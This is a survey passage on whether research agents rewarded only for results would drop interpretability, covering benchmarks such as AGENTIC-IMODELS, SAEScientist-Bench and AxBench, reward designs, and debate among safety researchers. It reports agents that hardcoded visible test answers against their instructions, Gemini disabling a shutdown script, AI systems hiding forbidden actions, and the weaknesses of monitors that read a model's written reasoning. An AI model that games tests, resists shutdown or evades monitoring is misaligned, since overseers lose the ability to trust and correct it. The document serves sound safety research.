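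### Agents that earned a score for interpretability

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent regression models, which predict a number from a table of data, such as a house's price from its size and age. An agent wrote a new type of model, received one score for prediction and one for interpretability, and used both to decide what to try next. The researchers measured prediction on 65 datasets.

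To measure interpretability, they had each model print a description of itself and asked a language model questions that it had to answer from this text alone. Suppose the description is

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

One question might be what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The correct answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. Other questions are about which input matters most, how the prediction changes when an input changes, or which input would produce a given output. The interpretability score is the share of questions that the language model answers correctly.

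The agents, Claude Code and Codex, produced 467 models in nine runs. The table compares two of these models with existing methods. The prediction rank runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Model | Prediction rank | Interpretability questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a neural network and the best existing predictor | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM, by Claude Code | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, by Codex | 0.36 | 80% |
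| Linear regression and a small decision tree | 0.60–0.82 | 66–69% |

When the agents had to improve both scores, they found models that predicted almost as well as the best existing method and were much easier to describe. But some agents gamed the interpretability score by writing the answers to the 43 questions they could see directly into a model's description, which their instructions forbade. Singh and colleagues discovered this because those models did much worse on 157 hidden questions. The figures in the table come from the hidden questions.

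The description can also differ from the model that makes the predictions. The researchers examined ten strong models. In eight of them, the agent had optimized the display separately, and some of these displays were simplifications. Suppose a prediction rises by 3 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays level up to 2. A description that gives only the average slope, 1.5, would imply a rise of 1.5 at an input of 1, which is half the true rise. Such a description can still score well if it leads to the right answers on most of the questions.

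The researchers then gave ten of the new models to four data-analysis agents as tools. The agents' scores rose by 8% to 73% on a benchmark that compares an agent's analysis with one by human experts, and the strongest agent gained the least. Pointing the agents to existing interpretability packages helped much less. An agent rewarded only for its score on this benchmark would therefore have a reason to use interpretable models. However, the agents had to explain the data, and the language model that graded their analyses also scored them for clarity, so the benefit might be smaller if only predictive accuracy counted.

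These results concern small models that the agents designed to be readable. Explaining an already trained language model is a different problem. The test questions measure whether another language model, rather than a person, can follow a description.

### Agents that searched for SAE latents

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task closer to ordinary interpretability research. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and must find which of 131,072 latents best represents it in Gemma-2-9B. It writes its own test texts, checks which latents respond, and submits its choice. The benchmark covers 20 concepts and scores each submitted latent in three ways.

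**Rank** measures how strongly the latent responds to the concept compared with all the others. If its average rank is r, and the average rank of a latent chosen by experts is e, then

rank score = 100 × 2e / (r + e)

If the experts' latent ranks 10th on average and the agent's ranks 30th, the agent scores 50. A latent that matches the experts' choice scores 100.

**Activation** measures how well the latent separates texts that express the concept from texts that don't. It rescales the AUROC so that guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100.

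**Steering** measures whether boosting the latent makes the model produce the concept. A language model rates the output from 0 to 4, and the benchmark subtracts the higher of two ratings, one for unsteered output and one for output steered in a random direction. If the ratings are 2.2 with the latent, 0.2 without steering and 0.4 with a random direction, the score is 100 × (2.2 − 0.4) / 4 = 45.

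The overall score is the average of the three. The experts' latents scored 85.56, and the best of ten agents, Kimi K3, scored 65.82. Agents came close to the experts on activation, where the best agent score was 92.91 and the experts' was 98.92, but were far behind on steering, at 31.47 against 57.75. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread the results of their own experiments.

SAEScientist-Bench scores agents on whether they find a latent that behaves in the right way. They don't have to explain their choice, and a lucky guess would score as well as a careful investigation. Agents also have to use the SAE, whereas on AxBench an agent trying to steer Gemma-2-9B could have written a prompt, which worked far better. SAEScientist-Bench therefore measures how well agents can do SAE research when required to, but not whether they would choose to do it.

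Scoring an agent's written explanations is difficult too. One common approach is to check whether an agent reaches the same explanation as a published study. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found that an agent can do this partly from memory. They asked Claude Opus 4.1 about a well-known analysis of how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to." Without running any experiments, it listed the relevant parts of the network and what each one does. Memory did not fully explain the agent's performance, since its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers mostly replaced its experimental results with noise. But an agent could still be rewarded for matching a published explanation without learning anything new about the model.

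### The missing comparison

None of these studies ran the same agents on the same problem with and without a reward for understanding. Singh and colleagues' agents produced readable models and Anthropic's agents produced training methods, but the two groups had different problems, tools and instructions as well as different rewards, so we can't tell how much the rewards mattered.

The closest thing to such a comparison is a side experiment in which Chen and colleagues reran the searches on sycophancy and power seeking, but let agents train a method only if a language model judged it sufficiently surprising. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, and the methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as before. In a separate behavioral audit, the new method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. An extra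 requirement can therefore change what agents investigate without lowering their benchmark scores, but agents can find a novel method without understanding the model.

Another limitation is that the Claude models in Anthropic's studies had already finished training. The scores influenced which methods the agents kept during a search, but did not change the agents. Their tendency to try steering and probes came from earlier training, the literature they read and the instructions they received. An agent trained on task scores over many projects might develop different tendencies.

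## The theoretical case that outcome rewards would lead agents to drop interpretability

Without a direct comparison of reward schemes, the claim that outcome rewards would end interpretability rests on an argument about incentives. The argument has four premises:

- A research agent learns to do whatever raises its reward.
- On the tasks that earn reward, simple baselines score at least as well as interpretability methods and take less effort.
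- Understanding a model earns nothing by itself.
- The agent doesn't discover a better interpretability method before it settles on the baselines.

If all four hold, the agent will stop doing interpretability. How much this matters depends on what exactly the agent stops doing.

### What an agent might drop

People use "dropping interpretability" for at least three outcomes.

**Dropping SAEs.** The agent finds other ways to work with activations, such as probes or trained steering directions.

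**Dropping all use of internals.** The agent works only with prompts, training data and outputs.

**Dropping the aim of human understanding.** The agent may use activations and weights heavily, but nobody has to know what they represent.

These outcomes can occur separately. An agent that steers with LoReFT has dropped SAEs but still edits activations. It has also stopped seeking human understanding, because LoReFT works whether or not anyone knows what the edit means. This agent has abandoned interpretability by Marks's definition, but not by the broad definition, since it still works with the model's internals.

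### Choosing methods by their scores

The premise that agents learn to do what raises reward is close to a description of how training works. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the strength of that effect. Suppose an agent chooses among five steering methods, and its chance of choosing each one is proportional to

exp(b × score)

where the score is the method's AxBench average and b sets how strongly the agent favors higher scores. At b = 0 it chooses at random. At b = 5, a method that scores 0.1 higher than another is 1.6 times as likely to be chosen, and at b = 20 it is 7.4 times as likely. The two right-hand columns show what happens if the agent can't use prompting.

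| Method | Score | b = 5 | b = 20 | b = 5, no prompting | b = 20, no prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 58.7% | 95.4% | – | – |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 27.3% | 4.5% | 66.3% | 98.1% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 10.2% | 0.1% | 24.6% | 1.9% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 2.2% | under 0.01% | 5.4% | under 0.01% |
| SAE | 0.165 | 1.5% | under 0.01% | 3.7% | under 0.01% |

The agent would still try the SAE about 15 times in 1,000 choices at b = 5, but about once in two million at b = 20.

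Without prompting, the agent always edits activations, because the other four methods in the table all do. This result depends partly on which methods the table includes. If the agent could also use LoRA, which changes weights and scored 0.615, it would choose LoRA 7% of the time at b = 20. With or without LoRA, the change of task leads the agent to use internals again, but not SAEs, and gives it no reason to learn what the activations mean.

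This illustration leaves out that real agents read papers, follow instructions, and combine and improve methods. It also gives every method the same starting chance, while real agents start with preferences. An agent that began ten times as likely to try the SAE would choose it 13% of the time at b = 5, but still almost never at b = 20. So an agent's initial interest in interpretability might survive weak selection by score but not strong selection.

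An agent's reward also depends on how well it uses a method. Tan and colleagues found that agents searching for SAE latents often confused a concept with the format of the text, and chose latents that made the model's writing worse. Such an agent would get less reward from using an SAE than an expert would, so it might drop the method. More skilled agents could get more reward from SAEs.

### Tasks on which baselines lose

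Good evidence supports the premise that simple baselines score at least as well as SAEs. Even Jørgensen and Hansen, who argue that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, got lower scores with their SAE than with prompting.

The claim about effort is less clear. For some models, an agent can download a trained SAE instead of paying to train one, but supervised methods also cost very little. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each synthetic example in AxBench, so the 144 training examples for a concept cost less than one cent.

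For methods that use model internals in general, whether the premise holds depends on the task. On ordinary steering, prompting has kept its lead as models have grown. In the paper that introduced RePS, Wu and colleagues found that prompting scored 1.486 on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model and 1.547 on the 27-billion-parameter one, while the best activation edits scored 1.230 and 1.269.

They also tested the opposite task, keeping a concept out of the answer. The score is calculated as before, except that the concept rating c becomes 2 − c. On the 12B model, a written instruction scored 1.297 and a RePS steering vector scored 1.035. The researchers then had users tell the model to ignore the instruction, using 20 concepts that work like rules, such as including a telephone number. The instruction now scored 0.427 and the steering vector 0.870. Larger models follow instructions better,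 including an attacker's, and on the 27B model the scores were 0.275 and 0.734.

An agent choosing between prompting and the steering vector on the 12B model at b = 5 would pick steering 21% of the time in the ordinary test and 90% of the time under attack. Part of that change may come from the two tests using different concepts. When the attack was a long series of examples that broke the rule, prompting worked about as well as steering if the instruction came after the user's message, but the model was then prone to reveal the instruction.

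Internals may also help when the behavior in question is too rare to observe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, has made this its main goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and someone who understands the model knows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

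10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating this by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take about 3 million. The example is deliberately simple, and the product would be badly wrong if the conditions were related.

In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) also argues that white-box methods are more promising for rare failures. He describes a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Only sampling its behavior on today's inputs would reveal nothing wrong.

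ARC has turned a simpler version of this problem into a public contest. Contestants receive the weights of a randomly initialized network and must predict the average activation of each hidden neuron within a fixed compute budget. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, they may use sampling, analysis of the weights, or both, and the leaderboard shows which approach works best.

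The contest rewards only outcomes, yet contestants have a reason to study internals because sampling improves slowly. The expected squared error of an average over N samples is the variance divided by N, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. AIcrowd explains that ARC's existing white-box methods beat sampling on wide networks but break down as networks get deeper. Trained networks are even harder, so this is not yet evidence about language models.

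These cases fit the limit that *Pando* places on white-box tools. Examining a model's internals can raise the reward only when the model's behavior leaves something unknown or is impractical to observe. Many benchmarks don't meet this condition because their designers need to know the right answers, and it is convenient to choose tasks where those answers are easy to get.

### When partial understanding pays

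By definition, an outcome reward depends only on the result, so it doesn't reward understanding by itself. Understanding can still increase the reward indirectly if it leads to a better result. For example, Heyman and Vandeputte studied how prompts change activations, then used what they learned to design a steering method that beat prompting.

One obstacle is that partial understanding may earn very little reward. For models that gave no reasons, the table compares the *Pando* results of an auditor using RelP with those of an auditor that had no tool, broken down by the number of fields in the hidden rule.

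| Fields in the rule | Identifying the fields (F1): no tool → RelP | Predicting decisions: no tool → RelP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% → 98.6% | 94.4% → 96.6% |
| 2 | 75.5% → 90.2% | 83.9% → 90.4% |
| 3 | 44.5% → 67.9% | 64.5% → 70.9% |
| 4 | 34.0% → 56.7% | 57.2% → 60.8% |

On rules with four fields, RelP improved the identification of fields by 22.7 points but predictions by only 3.6. A four-field rule contains 15 tests, and knowing which fields matter doesn't reveal the cutoff in each test. An agent rewarded for predictions would therefore receive little reward for progress on the hardest rules. It might drop RelP before working out how to find the cutoffs, even though finding them would make RelP much more valuable.

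The other obstacle is that the benefits of understanding a model can arrive after the reward. Suppose an agent can spend 100 hours studying a model and thereby save 2 hours on every later task with that model. The study breaks even after 50 tasks. It is a net loss of 98 hours if the agent's reward covers one task, but a net gain of 300 hours if the reward covers 200. A designer can therefore make understanding more attractive, without rewarding it directly, by rewarding an agent over many related tasks.

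### How pursuing a benchmark improved an internal method

The remaining premise is that agents won't find a better interpretability method through exploration before they drop interpretability. ReFT-r1 is a useful case because Wu and colleagues developed it alongside AxBench, and it scored more than three times as high as the SAE.

ReFT-r1 combines two methods that failed separately. The linear probe, which learns only to detect the concept, scored 0.098 on steering. A supervised steering vector, which learns only to make the example responses more likely, scored 0.026, the lowest of any method. ReFT-r1 trains one direction to do both. For each text, it averages the direction's k strongest activations and uses that average to set how strongly to steer. A penalty pushes the other activations toward zero. The researchers also trained directions for all 16,000 concepts in a published SAE list,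 producing a dictionary as large as an SAE's but built from labels.

Four months later, in the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues improved the plain steering vector. They kept the same basic training objective but varied the steering strength at random during training and tuned the settings carefully. The vector's average score on the same four sets of concepts was 0.650. Training with RePS raised this to 0.720, and at one layer of the 2B model the RePS vector scored 0.756, higher than prompting at 0.698.

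An agent at b = 20 that relied on the original scores would have chosen the plain steering vector about once in 36 million tries, so it would almost certainly never have found the improvement. A method's current score is therefore a poor guide to how good it could become, and an agent that relies too heavily on current scores will miss some of the best opportunities.

This case is evidence that a benchmark can speed up work on internal methods, but it doesn't show that a reward for the raw score would. The researchers already had prompting and kept working on activations because they wanted a method that they could inspect and that would be harder to circumvent. An agent rewarded only for the score would have had less reason to continue. The automated search on *Pando*, for instance, found no new kind of signal in the model's internals.

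### Paying for improvement instead of the raw score

With a raw-score reward, the agent earns 0.894 every time it uses AxBench's prompting method again. A designer could instead reward a new method for what it adds to the methods already available:

reward = best score with the new method − best score without it

Which methods this encourages depends on what is in the toolkit. If the toolkit contains only difference-in-means, which scored 0.239, the reward is 0.543 − 0.239 = 0.304 for ReFT-r1 and zero for the SAE. If it also contains prompting, the reward is zero for both. A designer who wants progress on activation methods could leave prompting out, but would then reward methods that nobody needs on that task.

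An SAE looks slightly more useful when methods are compared concept by concept. On AxBench, prompting beat the SAE on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. Using an SAE on the remaining few could increase an agent's reward, but only if the agent could identify those concepts in advance. Some of the SAE's wins are probably luck, since AxBench tests each concept on only five instructions. Kantamneni and colleagues' quiver-of-arrows test guards against mistaking such luck for a real advantage.

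Rewarding an agent only for improving on its existing methods makes exploration more valuable, because reusing an old method earns nothing. This reward doesn't favor interpretability over other new ideas, so an agent might well spend its time finding a better prompt. It can also give no reward to early versions of a method that later improves. ReFT-r1 would have earned nothing against a toolkit that included prompting, even though later work on the same kind of direction beat prompting in some conditions.

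### Paying for an analysis that helps on unseen tasks

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* (2025) proposes an outcome reward meant to make interpretability worthwhile. It uses "interpretability" to mean any white-box method that improves on methods based only on behavior. Under the proposal, one agent develops an interpretability method without knowing the tasks that will test it, and another agent has to solve those tasks using what the method produced.

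Each round has five steps:

1. The research agent writes an interpretability method.
2. The method analyzes the target model once and stores the result, which could be a set of SAE weights or a map of circuits. The cost of this analysis doesn't count against later tasks.
3. A second agent attempts each unseen task without the analysis, and the system records its performance and how much computation it used.
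4. The second agent attempts the same tasks with the analysis.
5. The research agent receives a reward for any gain in performance and any saving in computation, averaged over the tasks, and training updates it.

The proposal leaves the exact formula open but charges for computation linearly. A simple version for one task would be

reward = (performance with analysis − performance without) + c × (computation without − computation with)

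where c sets the value of saving computation.

A suitable task has an answer that takes a lot of work to predict from a model's behavior but is possible to check. For example, the task could be to estimate how well a model could perform with the best possible prompt, or to predict which of several training examples would improve the model most. In both cases, researchers can find the answer by brute force once and then use it to score any number of methods. The author thinks about 25 tasks would be enough for training, validation and testing combined.

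#### Why a task-specific probe earns little

Suppose there are ten unseen tasks and c is 0.001. Without help, the second agent scores 0.80 on each task and uses 100 units of computation. A general analysis of the model raises the score to 0.82 on every task and cuts the computation to 40 units. The reward for the analysis is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08 per task.

Now suppose the agent submits a probe that happens to suit one of the ten tasks perfectly. On that task, the score rises to 0.90 and the computation falls to 10 units, for a reward of 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19. The probe doesn't help with the other nine, so its average reward is 0.019, less than a quarter of the general analysis's reward.

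Some probes could still do well. The proposal mentions one that measures the model's confidence in any subject. Such a probe would help with many tasks, and anyone who labeled it "confidence" would have found something real about how the model works.

Storing the analysis also solves the problem of the 100-hour study. The time the research agent spends understanding the model doesn't have to be worthwhile for any single task, because many tasks benefit from it.

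Hiding the tasks does not fully prevent overfitting. The research agent is trained on scores from those tasks, so over many rounds it could adapt to them without seeing them, much as Anthropic's agents worked out test answers from the scores. A final set of tasks that never affects training would reveal the overfitting but not prevent it.

#### What the winning methods might look like

The author assigns probabilities to five outcomes, assuming that the search produces methods far better than the ones humans have developed. Each outcome is a level at which progress would stay for a year after the first success.

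| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A complete account of the model in terms of recognizable concepts | 5% |
| General structures, such as circuits or features, that explain most of the model's performance | 35% |
| A collection of task-specific tools with no systematic insight | 25% |
| Purely functional optimization beats interpretability on every reward used | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

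Purely functional optimization means getting better results without analyzing how the model works inside, for example with a much better way to search for prompts. The author suspects it would win at first, before the other outcomes appear.

The author therefore gives a 65% chance to outcomes that use the model's internals, but only a 40% chance to outcomes that offer a general account of the model. These numbers are one person's judgment from early 2025. Still, someone optimistic about automating interpretability thought it quite possible that a reward designed to favor interpretability would produce tools that teach people little.

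A commenter objected that the search might not produce interpretability, because the stored analysis doesn't have to make sense to a person. The author agreed that the result might not be an interpretability method in the current sense. The reward requires only that the second agent can use the analysis without first being trained on the target model's structure.

#### Tasks that need a judge

The author rules out tasks scored by an AI judge because, under strong optimization, the research agent would learn the judge's biases instead of learning about the model. Human raters also have biases, and they are too slow to score so many attempts.

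This excludes some of the tasks that safety researchers care about most. One is finding the situations in which a model behaves badly, because a judge has to decide what counts as bad behavior. AxBench would not qualify either, because a language model rates the responses. The rule-like concepts in the RePS paper come closer, since a script can check whether a response contains a telephone number, but a language model still rated fluency and relevance.

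Researchers would have to train on tasks they can check and hope that the analysis also helps with tasks they can't check. The author thinks this could work for telling deliberate underperformance from real failure, because estimating the best a model can do probably depends on the same internal structures. It seems less likely to work for detecting a model scheming toward a distant goal if the analysis was developed only on much shorter inputs.

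### Paying for short explanations

The alternative in *Prospects for Alignment Automation* is to reward the explanation for being short as well as accurate. The idea comes from ARC's work on measuring explanations. This would reward an agent directly for understanding the model, because finding a pattern in the model makes the explanation shorter.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* measures an explanation in bits:

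total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the details the explanation has to specify. The second measures how unlikely the model's behavior would still seem to someone who knew the explanation. An explanation with a lower total is better.

In ARC's example, the question is why an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

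| Explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE for three quarters of random inputs | 1 | 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 | 107.25 |
| One half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, and the last gate is an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation settles the question because either a statement or its opposite must be true. It takes 23 bits because it must specify the last gate and how 15 pairs of inputs and 7 pairs of gates match up.

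Under this measure, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has simply memorized a list of facts, unless someone finds an explanation with a lower total. A collection of unrelated tools would tend to score badly because each tool adds to the length. According to the proposal, a suitable version of this measure could keep task-specific tools from piling up and purely functional optimization from winning out.

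Nobody has a version that works for large models. The author considers unseen tasks more promising because they only need to work in practice, while a general measure of explanation length may require a theoretical breakthrough. ARC's own test cases are still far smaller than the language models in this debate, which have billions of parameters. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which ARC offers as challenging tests for anyone who hopes to understand neural networks fully.

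Even a short explanation may be unreadable to people. ARC says it is not aiming for human understanding. Its explanations would be in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself.

The explanations would still have to contain real information about the network. ARC noticed that an explanation containing only the answer to the question could satisfy an early version of its goal. ARC fixed this by requiring accurate estimates on randomly chosen questions, much as the two-agent proposal uses unseen tasks.

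Rewarding human understanding would require a different measurement, such as whether people who read an explanation can predict what the model will do. Collecting these predictions would be slow and expensive, and an agent might learn to write explanations that only seem clear. Comparing an agent's explanation with a correct one is no easier because, as Haklay and colleagues point out, agents' explanations are open-ended and vary from run to run, and there is often no established correct explanation.

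## Arguments over whether dropping interpretability would matter

If agents rewarded for results stop trying to understand models, whether safety suffers depends on what people need interpretability for and whether simpler methods can do the same jobs.

### Interpretability as a means to safer models

Most safety researchers want interpretability because they want models that behave well. On this view, a developer who can make a model safer more cheaply with a probe or a prompt should do so. Insisting on a method people can understand would mean catching fewer harmful requests or spending money that could have paid for another safeguard.

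Black-box methods can also explain behavior. When Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, it varied the prompt and watched what changed, much as researchers do when they edit activations. Nanda described these tests to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. In one test, the prompt said that the researchers would delete Gemini and replace it with a better model once it finished its task, and Gemini did not stop them. This result, which the team got without examining activations, is evidence against self-preservation as the motive.

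A method that loses to a baseline can still be worth having. Nanda told Wiblin that he expects no single technique to guarantee safety and wants several imperfect safeguards in layers. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's outputs misses 10% of dangerous actions, and one that uses the model's activations misses 30%. If the misses are unrelated, only 3% of dangerous actions get past both. If the activation monitor misses everything the output monitor misses, 10% still get through. The error rates alone don't show how much the misses overlap.

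Layering monitors is a good reason to keep using a model's internals, but the second monitor doesn't have to be interpretable, so a plain probe would be enough.

### Two lessons of a strong baseline

Marks draws two lessons from cases where a simple baseline does as well as an interpretability method. The first is that the method's success was less impressive than it seemed, so it is weaker evidence that techniques such as SAEs are useful. The second is that interpretability as a whole matters less, because it beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than researchers thought.

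The lesson depends on the baseline. In one experiment, Marks and others trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged researchers to find it. SAEs at first seemed the best tool, but a semantic search of the training data, which looks for passages with a given meaning, also worked well. Marks takes this almost entirely as a lesson about the field, because it showed that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realized.

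Marks takes a different view of the dataset faults that Kantamneni and colleagues found, because the baseline there was a linear probe used for discovery. He considers such a probe arguably an interpretability technique, so most of the credit moves from one interpretability technique to another. Deleting gendered words, which matched SHIFT on the biographies, is plainly not interpretability, so by Marks's rule that result counts against the field.

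Conclusions about the whole field depend on how researchers chose the tasks. Suppose interpretability has an advantage on half of all important tasks. If researchers picked five important tasks at random, there would be only about a 3% chance that it had no advantage on any of them. If it has an advantage on a tenth of important tasks, the chance is about 59%. Finding no advantage on any of the five would therefore be strong evidence against a widespread advantage, but weak evidence against a narrow one.

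Researchers mostly picked tasks with known answers, because those are easy to score. Marks has been disappointed by the choice of tasks, and thinks interpretability had no realistic chance of being more useful than other methods on many of them.

### Two classifiers that agree on every available example

Training a probe and measuring whether it works both require labeled examples. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases where the right examples don't exist. In these situations, people want to supervise how a model reaches its answers but have no data that distinguish good ways from bad ones.

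For example, suppose two classifiers judge whether computer programs contain bugs. Classifier A flags a program if it has a bug, and classifier B flags a program if a human reviewer would notice a bug. The only available data are programs simple enough for reviewers to judge correctly.

| Program | Classifier A | Classifier B | In the available data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | Passes it | Passes it | Yes |
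| Obvious bug | Flags it | Flags it | Yes |
| Subtle bug | Flags it | Passes it | No |

Both classifiers are 100% accurate on the available data. A developer who has one of them, and wants to know which, can update the odds with Bayes' rule:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Both classifiers give the same answer on every example, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds after a million examples are the same as at the start. If the data includes a few subtle bugs that the reviewers mislabeled, B will even score higher than A.

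The two classifiers must compute their answers differently, so someone who could read the computation might tell them apart. In Marks's example, one mechanism gives people the answer the model believes is correct, and the other gives them the answer they believe is correct. He sees SHIFT, which stopped a classifier from using gender without any examples of male nurses, as a small demonstration of how interpretability could help.

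A commenter posed a serious challenge to Marks, asking whether the problem would ever arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as they would into interpretability. In the example, one subtle bug planted by an expert would be enough to tell A from B. A developer who has complicated programs but no labels for them could pay experts to examine a few that the classifier passed. The developer would not need many examples, since Tyagi and Heimersheim got useful probes from ten or fewer positive ones.

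Planting examples works less well when the model is better at the task than any available expert, because people can only plant bugs they can think of. It can also fail if the model can tell planted cases from real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized invented scenarios as tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model could also detect text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing test cases.

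SHIFT itself may have used such data, since its SAEs were trained on a large and varied collection of text that surely mentions some male nurses. Still, a person could probably have interpreted the latents just as well from the biased biographies alone. For example, a latent that responds only to female pronouns would be easy to recognize there. The biographies could not rule out that it responds to those pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but that would be odd. For subtler behavior, the alternative explanations may be more plausible.

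*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) tested how well interpretability works without labels, using individual neurons instead of SAE latents. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so it can serve as a detector or a steering direction without extra training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output.

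The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, which also work without labels, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Marks and the skeptical commenter could both accept the detection result. They disagree about how often developers will be unable to get labels.

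### Faults that nobody anticipated

A benchmark measures only the faults its designers had in mind. A test for sycophancy won't reveal that a model deletes incriminating files, and a research agent rewarded for its score on that test has no incentive to look for other faults. Reading the model's internals might expose a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

Marks guesses, without a calculation, that finding unanticipated faults accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He had the impression that Nanda and Rajamanoharan thought it accounted for nearly all of the value. If black-box methods became good at finding such faults, someone with Marks's view would lose about a third of their reason to do interpretability, while someone who valued it only for finding them would lose almost all of theirs.

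Black-box methods, which work without access to a model's internals, do find surprises, since anyone who reads enough of a model's responses will notice some behavior that no benchmark covers. In his exchange with Marks, Rajamanoharan wrote that it was unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than black-box methods or other methods that don't need a large upfront investment. When his team tried black-box methods, the explanations were often good enough. He still considers interpretability worth pursuing because, although black-box methods can explain much of what models do today, later models may be harder to explain this way.

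One reason for concern is that black-box explanations rely heavily on what models write while they reason. Nanda told Wiblin about a study in which researchers asked models to compare two things, such as the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminum, and then asked again with the order reversed. The models sometimes gave contradictory answers, supporting each with plausible facts and never mentioning that the order had influenced them.

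Nanda thinks a model's written reasoning can be useful even if it isn't a faithful record. He cares about whether the model could do something difficult, such as sabotaging a program, without writing down anything that reveals it. But he also called monitoring models through their written reasoning "very fragile" and warned developers against doing things that would ruin it. Following that advice could mean giving up some training methods that make models more capable.

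An explanation that works for one model may also fail for another. The research group Palisade found that the instruction that stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown did not always work on some of OpenAI's Codex models. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team could only speculate about why, because it had no access to those models' internals.

A method can also score well without doing what it is meant to do. Researchers often judge "unlearning" methods by whether a model does worse on questions about a dangerous topic. Nanda told Wiblin that the field should rename itself "knowledge suppression," because a model can fail such questions while the knowledge is still there. The difference matters to a company that publishes a model's weights, since anyone with the weights can undo the suppression fairly easily. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine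 models that had supposedly unlearned facts about cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

An agent rewarded for lowering the test score would have earned its reward by hiding the knowledge. But a designer who suspects this can check without interpretability, by adding a test in which someone tries to restore the knowledge with further training. Looking inside the model is most valuable before anyone has thought of the right test.

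### What Anthropic's team now wants from interpretability

Rajamanoharan's concern about later models has become more pressing. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, it has moved toward work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward basic research on how models think and generalize.

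Lindsey argues that interpretability has become necessary for current safety work, partly because monitoring models through their outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to improve monitors that read activations directly.

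AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and his team has put a lot of work into such investigations.

The results on written reasoning are good evidence that an important baseline is getting weaker, but they don't show that interpretability can replace it. When a model doesn't write out its reasoning, it is harder to monitor from its text, but its activations are no easier to understand. Donnelly and colleagues, for instance, had only limited success in using a model's activations to detect when it suspected a test but didn't say so.

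A monitor that reads activations could also be a probe whose workings nobody understands. Training it would require examples of misbehavior that the model kept out of its writing, and these are hard to collect because people usually learn about misbehavior from what a model writes or does. Marks describes a similar situation, in which the data needed to isolate the fault are missing.

Investigations are a stronger argument for understanding, because an investigation is meant to produce an explanation. A prompt that keeps a behavior from recurring doesn't show the public why it happened. An agent rewarded only for preventing a recurrence might find such a prompt and have no reason to look for the cause.

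### Criticism of the pragmatic approach

Google DeepMind's team kept working on interpretability when it began judging its work by practical tasks. Some critics think the field could still lose most of what made it valuable because of this change.

One criticism is that a proxy task can become a worse measure of what it was meant to test as researchers get better at it. For example, the hidden-goal contest was meant to test whether researchers could discover a model's hidden goal. But the data they received included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could look for those instead of studying the model. Nanda and his colleagues still admire the experiment, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* they doubt that looking for such documents would work on a real case.

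They recommend that researchers regularly look for ways to succeed at the task without making progress on the real goal, and change the task when they find one. This is sensible, but it doesn't help researchers recognize drift they haven't imagined. Testing on a second benchmark can expose drift, as it did for one prompt-injection method in Chen and colleagues' study, but not if both benchmarks have the same flaw.

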